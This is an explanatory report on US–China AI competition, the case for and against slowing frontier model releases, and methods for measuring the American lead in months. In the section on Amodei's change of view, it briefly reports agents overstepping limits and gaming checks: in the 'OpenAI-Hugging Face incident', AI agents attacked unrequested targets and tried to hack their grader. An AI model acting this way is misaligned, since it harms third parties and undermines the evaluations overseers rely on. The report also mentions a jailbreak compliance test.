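# US–China AI Competition and the Argument over Slowing Frontier Releases

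## Background: the competitors, their models and the decision to be made

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they compete for customers and for the technical lead. Politicians increasingly treat this as a contest between nations. US President Donald Trump opposes calls to slow AI development, arguing that the United States is ahead of China and has to stay there. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, sees competition as a reason to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) warns that commercial competition can start a race to the bottom and so make the risks of AI worse. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead over China, but he and Trump differ over whether to give up any of that lead for safety.

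### The competitors

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a developer adjusts during training until the system can write, program or reason usefully. The main US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, limits the contest at the top to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

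China has a longer list of competitors. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the younger companies best known abroad, Alibaba and ByteDance are technology giants with models of their own, and Gul names about ten more firms that maintain a model family. Some are unlikely entrants, such as Meituan, a food-delivery company that entered the field in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Alibaba and Tencent train their own models but also back Moonshot, according to Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*. The front runner among the Chinese firms changes. For anyone weighing a slowdown, the practical point is Gul's observation that one or two of these companies could fail badly without removing China from the frontier.

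The table lists the ten developers that matter most here. The last column counts the 2025 models from each that the research group Epoch AI judged notable, as charted in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI counts a model as notable for historical significance or heavy citation as well as for advancing the state of the art, so the column roughly indicates how active each developer is but is a poor guide to who is ahead.

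| Developer | Country | Best-known models | Kind of company | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT | AI company | 19 |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini | AI arm of Google | 12 (all of Google) |
| Anthropic | US | Claude | AI company | 7 |
| xAI | US | Grok | AI company | 5 |
| Meta | US | Llama | Owner of Facebook | 3 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | E-commerce and cloud giant | 11 |
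| DeepSeek | China | V and R series | Offshoot of a hedge fund | 4 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Start-up | 3 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM | Spin-off from Tsinghua University | 3 |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao, Seedance | Owner of TikTok | 3 |

In this debate, "Western" AI mostly means American AI. For 2025, Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China and two from all of Europe.

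### Models, chips and copying

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and it can lose that status within weeks. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as having been at the frontier only weeks before. The lead is the gap between the best American and the best Chinese models, usually given in months.

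Developers also differ in how they let people use their models. Users can reach a closed model, such as Claude, only through a service run by its developer or a partner, and they never get a copy of the model. An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. In practice, hardware limits who can run K3. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* puts its weights at about 1.4 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary PC. K3 is also not fully open source, because Moonshot has not published all its training data or every part of the training process.

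American frontier companies mostly keep their models closed, while most of the leading Chinese companies give their best models away. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which also publishes on AI risk, finds that it is hard to make money this way and reports that China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Compute is the processing power of the chips used to train and run models. Analysts often measure it in equivalents of a standard chip, Nvidia's H100, and the world's AI compute has reached 17.1 million H100 equivalents, according to Stanford HAI. Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. Since 2019, the American and Dutch governments have blocked the Dutch firm ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines, which no other company makes.

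In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. The technique is not improper in itself. DeepSeek (2025) used it to make six small models from its own larger R1, and invited others to do the same with R1's outputs. Disputes arise when a company distils a rival's closed model without permission. White House officials have accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot had not publicly responded when Digital Trends reported the accusation.

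### From DeepSeek R1 to Anthropic's training delay

Five events shaped the current debate. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it said matched OpenAI's o1. Nvidia soon afterwards lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, and Amodei, in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, said that DeepSeek was perhaps joining the handful of companies able to train frontier models. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot launched Kimi K3. In blind tests, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites and apps, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) cites an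 independent British test in which it was far behind frontier models in cyber capabilities. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed that the frontier needs pacing, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model.

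### Where a developer can hold back

Anthropic restricted a finished model in April and postponed an unbuilt one in November. The two decisions have different effects because they came at different stages of developing and releasing a model, though newspapers may call both "slowing AI".

Developing a model starts with training. The first and usually longest phase, pretraining, sets the model's weights from a vast body of data. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company wanted time to protect its weights better against theft and to improve alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developer intends. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic says it will wait longer if the improvements are not good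 enough by January. Customers would have noticed little, because a delay in training affects the following year's models and leaves the current ones on sale. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9.

Developers normally use a new model in-house before anyone else can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says this period lasts weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. For the later GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues could trace only three weeks of access by an outside tester, though OpenAI may have run the model internally for longer. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the announcement. A developer may also keep a model in-house permanently,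 which *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) includes in its description of internal deployment.

Internal use matters for a slowdown because developers use their models to help build the next ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines an internally deployed model by its tasks, such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining the developer's core systems, whether or not the public can use the same model. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. Twenty forecasts are weak evidence of what companies will do, but the researchers described a real commercial incentive to keep such models internal. A developer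 that wants to slow down at this stage has to limit its own use of the model. Anthropic is trying one such limit. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable, though safety and security research may proceed.

A developer can also give only a limited group access to a model. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, received Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said at the time that it had no plans to make the model generally available.

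Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). It came with safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, described Claude Mythos 5 as the same model without the classifiers, open only to a small group that already had Mythos Preview. A model can thus be at two stages at once, with its full abilities in limited access and a guarded version on general sale.

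The last stage is publication of the weights, which developers of closed models never reach. It can coincide with public release, as it did for DeepSeek R1, or come later. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27, a date that WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026) confirms. Until then, Moonshot could still have decided not to publish them. A company can quickly withdraw a service or tighten its safeguards, but it cannot recall weights that other people have copied, and anyone who has them can alter the model, including its safeguards.

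Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which model capabilities improve, without halting development. Amodei wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and to let outside evaluators confirm the work, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. A release delay means holding back a finished model from the public while development continues. A restricted release means making a model available only to selected users or with some abilities blocked.

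A company can withhold a model for three months and use it during that time to build a better one, so a release delay doesn't necessarily slow the improvement of capabilities and may even speed it up. Delaney and colleagues think companies may become reluctant to release models that greatly speed up research, for fear of helping competitors. A delay for that reason would not be a sign of caution. Release delays do postpone access for paying customers, criminals and rivals hoping to distil the model's answers. They also make it harder to compare countries, since a Chinese model that matches the best American model on sale may still trail one that an American company uses only in-house.

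### The question to be judged

Suppose an American company leads and the best Chinese models are some months behind (80,000 Hours estimates about six). The decision is whether the leader should slow down, by how much, and in what way. A six-week delay to training and a six-month ban on publishing weights both count as slowing down, but they have very different drawbacks and protect very different things.

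To judge such a proposal, we have to set out the arguments for racing and for slowing, measure the lead and the pace of Chinese releases, find out what keeps the followers close, and estimate how much of the lead a given slowdown would use up. We also have to test whether competition reduces safety work, and compare ways of slowing down, first for the leader alone and then together with China.

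## Stating the arguments for racing and for slowing

In September 2026, Trump rejected a slowdown because of the rivalry with China, while Amodei asked for one only as far as the rivalry allowed. Western critics replied that talk of a race was itself dangerous, and Chinese officials and newspapers that the real aim was to hold China back. These four positions share more premises than their tone suggests.

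### Winning the race

The Trump administration set out its position in July 2025 in its *2025 AI Action Plan*, whose official title begins *Winning the Race*. In the introduction, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers*, the White House compared AI with the space race. It predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and reap economic and military benefits.

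The administration mostly proposed to remove obstacles. It told agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, to weigh a state's AI regulations before giving it AI funding, and to review investigations the Federal Trade Commission began under President Biden. But it also conceded that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It asked for research on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and on controlling and testing AI systems, none of which requires a developer to slow down.

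By September 2026 the debate had grown harsher. Trump called demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and Amodei has said he agrees.

Technology executives had been making the same case for longer. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the training-data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also cites an essay in which the investor Marc Andreessen opposed safety regulation because he saw Chinese domination as the greatest risk of AI. In its March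 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI said the American lead was not wide and was narrowing. It also warned that the race would effectively be over if American developers lost the right to train on copyrighted works while Chinese developers kept access.

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) describes two ways a country could win the AI race. It could produce the open-weight model on which everyone else builds, or it could be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens the US's chances of both. Leavy argues that inspections and tests before release suit a company that keeps its model to itself but would discourage American open-weight models. China already leads in that field, and users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

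### Building a lead and spending it on safety

Anthropic also wants the United States to stay ahead, but it regards the lead as a means to an end. Co-founder Jack Clark told a House committee that AI built in authoritarian countries will carry authoritarianism with it, whatever its builders want, and that winning the race is necessary but not sufficient (Clark, 2025).

Anthropic gives its fullest account in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May. It first argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and punishment, and that powerful AI may remove that limit. It then says that a government can put a new model's abilities to military use within weeks. Lastly, it argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind.

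Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and it thinks tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure one. In its favourable scenario, China doesn't match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set rules. In the unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind, cheaper, and used across much of the world. Anthropic also expects a large lead to help with safety talks by giving Beijing more reason to cooperate. It did not propose in May that anyone slow down.

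In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were so weak that studying them for alignment would have been like doing psychology on bacteria. By September, two developments had changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. And in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

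Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He warns that if the democracies slow down on their own by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could pull ahead.

Amodei would like a delay of a year or two, but in May Anthropic put the American lead at several months at least. If every month of delay uses up a month of lead, a lead of several months would run out before a year's delay ended. For the United States to stay ahead, either the lead has to grow first, which is why Amodei also calls for chip controls, or China has to slow down too, or each month of delay has to reduce the lead by less than a month.

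Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the shortfall is much larger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than any US lead could cover. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the CCP seemed set on racing regardless, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China", which is roughly the position Amodei starts from.

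### The race as the danger

The philosopher Stephen Cave and the AI-risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh set out the classic version of this view in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separated the dangers of talking about a race, which exist even if nobody is racing, from those of racing and of somebody winning. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race to superintelligence went beyond the evidence that China was in one.

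Talk can do harm through what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which one country arms itself for defence, its rival sees preparation for attack and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for not discussing this dilemma and for making conflict more likely by stressing hostility over cooperation.

In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report on what Beijing might do if it believed that American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the board. An overwhelming American lead could convince Beijing that it had little time left to act, and it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable.

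Anthropic expects the opposite, that an overwhelming advantage would deter aggression. Both views could be right at different times. A country that is hopelessly behind has little to gain from attacking, but one that sees the gap opening has a reason to act early. The most dangerous period would then be while the leader is still building its lead, which on Anthropic's timetable is between now and 2028.

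The position is stronger as criticism than as policy. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough AI capability to defend themselves. He objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* is harsher and likens Anthropic's papers to religious doctrine, confident and closed to contrary evidence. The comparison is partly unfair, because Anthropic gives a good deal of evidence about chips and distillation. But it gives none for its claim that Beijing will be more willing to discuss safety once it is further behind, and much of its strategy depends on that claim.

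### The Chinese replies

The day after Amodei published his essay, the state-run Global Times replied that the proposal looked like a rational statement about safety but was in essence a "Cold War playbook". Its *Targeting China's AI* objected to banning sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, cracking down on distillation, and protecting model weights better against theft. The last measure is hard to see as containment, since an American company that secures its own weights takes nothing from China.

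However, the newspaper was right about the sequence. It described a plan to widen the technology gap first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards, and Anthropic had written in May that the prospects for engagement are best when the American advantage is large. The newspaper went beyond the texts when it claimed that the true purpose was to preserve an American monopoly.

ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. It also reports that the commerce ministry called American complaints about distillation groundless, said many AI companies use the technique, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly. A top security official accused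 "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to WYSO.

Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (March 2025) called the narrative a reflection of American anxiety and quoted an expert who predicted that blockades would make Chinese companies speed up their own research. Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (July 2026) contrasted what it called American "militarization" of frontier models with China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks countries to be prudent with military AI.

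Chinese leaders acknowledge the risks of AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for a faster start on a system to manage them, and Xi Jinping wants a global governance framework. But none of these replies includes an offer to slow down, and "working together" is vague. Washington's request is just as vague. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if the United States wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to chips, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

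### Who gains from each argument

Nearly everyone who has taken a side stands to gain from it. Wang's company sold training data to AI developers, and Andreessen's firm invests in technology start-ups. Chipmakers such as Nvidia profit when companies race to build data centres and would profit further from selling freely to China, so they have reason to favour the race and oppose export controls. The Chinese government wants the chips, and the American government wants the economic and military advantages that its plan describes.

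Anthropic's interests get the most attention because it asks for restraint and has also repeatedly pressed for limits on chip sales, which hold back its Chinese competitors. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to go public. A company in first place has an obvious reason to want everyone to slow down together. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can start a race to the bottom, but would not leave the industry to police itself.

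Some of Anthropic's choices cost it money. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, and Chhabra told senators that no other frontier company had done so. More importantly, chip controls have the same effect on Chinese developers whoever recommends them. A speaker's self-interest matters most when outsiders can't check the claim. They can only partly check Amodei's statement that progress has sped up drastically since the summer, because the best evidence is inside the companies.

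### Five premises behind the case against slowing

The case against slowing can be reduced to five premises:

1. A Chinese lead would be very harmful.
2. China would not slow down if the United States did.
3. The American lead is small.
4. Each month of slowing costs a month of lead.
5. The safety gained is worth less than the lead lost.

The case needs all five. If China would slow too, for example, the United States loses nothing relative to China by slowing, and if the US lead is large, it can lose some of it and stay ahead. The table shows roughly where each camp stands.

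| Premise | Win the race | Build a lead and spend it | The race is the danger | Chinese officials and state media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese lead would be very harmful | Accept | Accept | Accept in part, but find it poorly argued | Reject |
| China would not slow | Accept | Accept for now, and hope to bargain from strength | Want to test it | Call for cooperation without offering to slow |
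| The lead is small | Accept, while stressing that the US is ahead | Accept, and want a larger one | Doubt that one number can describe it | Say that nobody can exclude China |
| A month of slowing costs a month | Assume it | Assume it in setting the cap | Say little | Say little |
| Safety gained is worth less than lead lost | Accept | Reject, up to the size of the lead | Reject | Say little |

Trump and Amodei agree on most of the premises in the table. They disagree about the last one, which Amodei rejects only within limits. He has long taken the danger of falling behind seriously. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down with AI legislation "absolutely correct".

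How long the leader can delay without losing its lead depends on the fourth premise. If the lead is *L* months and each month of delay shortens it by *c* months, then after a delay of *s* months the lead is *L* − *cs* months, and it disappears when *s* = *L*/*c*. With *c* = 1, a six-month lead disappears after six months of delay, which is Amodei's cap. If *c* is one half, the same lead lasts through a year of delay. If slowing the leader slows the follower by the same amount, *c* is zero and delay does not shorten the lead.

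There is reason to think *c* is below one. Chinese developers benefit from coming second because they can copy proven methods and learn from American models, so a slower leader gives them less to work with. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes from this that slowing is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, instead disputes that the lead is small, arguing that the US has about nine times China's AI compute and that this matters more than the few months between models.

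Politicians and companies also use the case against slowing to oppose measures that would hardly slow anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%. The estimate is rough and doesn't cover a deliberate slowdown like the one Amodei wants. But it means someone can accept all five premises and still have little reason to oppose, say, a rule requiring companies to test their models.

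### What a Chinese lead would give militarily

The first premise concerns a Chinese lead, but a modest slowdown would only shrink the American lead. Anthropic thinks even near-parity would be bad, though the worst harms that people cite against slowing, such as military domination, depend on China being ahead.

The strongest argument that even a few months' lead matters concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, the CCP could have used it to find and combine software flaws and get further into American infrastructure. The model has already helped with defence too, as the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A Chinese analyst described China as far behind, writing that it was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic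 Gatling gun.

The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily cites a Financial Times report from June 2026 that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos in offensive cyber missions. If the report is right, the US government turned a lead of months into a military tool about two months after Anthropic announced the model in April. That supports Anthropic's claim about speed, though the newspaper cites the report for a different purpose. It also explains why Beijing might fear an American lead as much as Washington fears a Chinese one.

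Drones are a weaker example. Amodei names AI-driven drones as a way China could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard replies that somebody still has to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and get the equipment to the battlefield, and a higher benchmark score is no substitute for any of this. He would ask whether any supposed advantage works reliably outside a test, defeats the other side's countermeasures, can operate at scale, and will outlast the next model release. The objection isn't decisive, because better software can improve drones that an army already owns, and Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is using DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles. But dominating democracies would take far more than improved drones, and a few months' lead isn't long enough to achieve it.

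The only country to drop atom bombs did so while it had a monopoly, as a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* points out, and using the bomb became very dangerous once others had it. This suggests that a large lead can be dangerous whoever holds it. The comparison is only partial, though. The American monopoly lasted four years, and a nuclear attack is impossible to hide. Governments can often deny cyberattacks, so parity may do less to restrain them.

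### What it would give economically

An economic advantage takes longer to build up. The US federal government wrote in its plan that the bottleneck is large organisations' slow adoption of models, not necessarily the supply of them, and that fields such as healthcare are especially slow. A hospital that takes three years to adopt AI is little affected by which country had the best model in any one quarter.

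Anthropic divides the competition into four parts: how capable the models are, how well each country uses them at home, how widely it sells them abroad, and how politically stable it stays through the economic change. It considers capability the most important. Yet in its unfavourable scenario, China gains the advantage with slightly weaker models because it adopts them faster and sells them for less. Leavy has a similar worry about Qwen. Whether developing countries build on Chinese AI depends heavily on price and openness, and American companies could fall behind on both even if they keep the best model.

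So the economic argument for racing supports adoption, cheap models and perhaps American open-weight releases, but it has much less bearing on whether Anthropic should begin training its next model in November or January.

### Whether there is a finish line

A Chinese lead would be much worse if it could become permanent. The White House's comparison with the space race suggests that the competition has a finish line, which Leavy identifies as superintelligence. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing contest that neither side conclusively wins. If Anthropic is right, a country that falls behind for six months can catch up, as China has been doing, and losing the lead would be a temporary setback.

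Anthropic weakens this point in the same paper by writing about locking in a lead and about a "breakaway opportunity" in 2026. It reasons that a company with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and that the company's models increasingly help build their successors. Such a lead matters even if the race has no finish line. If the capability of the best models doubles every six months, a developer six months ahead has models twice as capable as its rival's. If the doubling time falls to three months, the same six-month lead means models four times as capable.

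Whether the leader breaks away depends on how much AI speeds up its own development and how much the follower can copy. Chinese developers have stayed close so far with far less compute, which is some evidence against an early breakaway. But that evidence comes mostly from a period when people did nearly all the research, so it may not hold for long.

### Whether the winner would control what it built

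Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. In discussing safety, Amodei warns that AI may escape human control and threaten humanity, but he treats the same AI as an obedient tool of the Chinese state when he discusses China.

In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei answers that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they would be able to dominate democracies. He is saying that a Chinese lead would be bad whether or not the AI obeyed, so his two claims are consistent.

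He is less convincing when he says that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks. The swarm that alarmed him was OpenAI's, and Amodei reports similar, less severe incidents at other companies, including his own. Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers take less care. Anthropic cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But that test measures whether a model helps a malicious user, and a model that refuses such users could still escape its developer's control.

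The harm of a Chinese lead therefore depends on when it comes. If China pulled ahead while nobody could reliably control the most capable models, the harm would be the extra risk from less careful developers, since American developers would be running a risk too. If it pulled ahead after someone had learned to control them, the CCP would have enormously powerful models that obeyed it. The second outcome is the stronger reason to race, and it can happen only after somebody has done the safety work that a slowdown would allow time for.

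## Measuring how far behind Chinese models are

Both sides of the argument quote figures for the US lead over China because its size would determine how long the United States could slow down before China caught up. These figures vary widely. In July 2026, one analyst calculated three gaps for the Chinese model Kimi K3, of one and a half months, five months and nearly nine months, and all three were defensible. They differ because the analyst used different tests and because "behind" has two meanings.

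### Turning scores into months

Testers usually measure a model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and most results are percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap has narrowed, but this figure doesn't show how many months China needs to catch up, because six points may be two weeks of progress on one test and a year on another.

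Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the American lead even smaller, at 2.7% on a ranking of users' preferences. In such rankings, people choose the better of two anonymous answers, and a formula turns their votes into ratings. The ratings have no natural zero, so the percentage depends on where the scale starts. Users also reward only the differences they notice, and two models may write equally pleasant emails even if one is far better at a week-long programming job.

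Analysts usually measure the gap in months by taking the Chinese model's score, finding when an American model first reached it, and counting the time from then to the Chinese release. This is the backward-looking gap, which *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes as how long ago the frontier had the follower's current performance. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current performance. It is a forecast that depends on guesses about chips, staff and how much AI speeds up research.

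Suppose the leader is *G* points ahead and has been improving at *v* points a month, and the follower will improve at *w* points a month. The backward-looking gap is then about *G*/*v* months and the forward-looking gap about *G*/*w* months, so the two are equal if both countries improve at the same steady rate. They differ when the leader has just made a sudden jump. The leader may have been at the follower's level only a few weeks ago, which makes the backward-looking gap short, but the follower could still need a year to make the same jump.

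Nearly all published estimates are backward-looking, but a decision about slowing depends mainly on the forward-looking gap. That gap is the time Chinese companies would need to catch up if American companies stopped improving today.

Companies release models in steps, so there is seldom an American model with exactly the same score as a given Chinese model. Matching the Chinese model to the nearest American model below it overstates the gap, and matching it to the nearest one above understates it. An analyst can instead interpolate between the two, or fit a line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines.

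The backward-looking gap also grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then drops suddenly. Most estimates describe the day of a Chinese release, when the gap is smallest. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, though K3 had not become any worse.

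### Item response theory

Comparing scores over several years is difficult because old tests become too easy to separate the best models, and new tests are too hard for old models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era and that measuring all models on one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, offers a way around this problem. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate both the students' ability and the questions' difficulty when neither is known in advance. The method rates a question as hard if only the strongest students solve it, and it rates students as more able if they solve hard questions.

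CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the simplest version. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

If a model's ability equals the difficulty, it has an even chance of success, and that chance approaches one as ability rises further above difficulty. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best reproduce all the results.

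CAISI reports abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. In April 2026 it scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works with whole benchmarks and adds a slope *a* for each one. A model's expected score is σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − δⱼ)), so when the slope is steep, a small difference in ability produces a large difference in score. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them.

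Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024. This makes the index convenient for measuring leads, because a given gap in points represents the same amount of time anywhere on the scale. One point is about 26 days, and five points are a little over four months.

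Unlike a plain average, the method doesn't require every model to take the same tests or anyone to decide by hand how much each test counts, although CAISI does give its subject areas equal weight. Its main weakness is that it reduces ability to one number. A model that writes excellent websites but is poor at advanced mathematics gets a middling score that reflects neither ability. Scores also change when Epoch recalculates the index, so only figures from the same calculation are safe to compare. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, had 160 points in July 2026 and 162.5 in September.

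### The main estimates

Epoch AI has the longest record. According to its analysis of models up to December 2025, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. A government that assumed a seven-month lead would have overestimated it by three months when the gap was narrowest and underestimated it by seven months when the gap was widest.

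In May 2026, Epoch AI published a smaller figure that people often quote as if it were the same measurement. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had been four months, or eight points on the index, behind the best closed ones. (An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and seven points.) At 14 points a year, however, an eight-point gap should equal nearly seven months, not four.

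Most of the discrepancy comes from the generous matching rule described in Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*. Epoch recalculates the index many times on resampled test results. It counts an open model as caught up with an older frontier model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that is probably still behind can count as level. A stricter rule, based on the open model's central score, gives a lag of six months. The four-month figure is best read as the shortest lag consistent with the data.

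CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek had reported results level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

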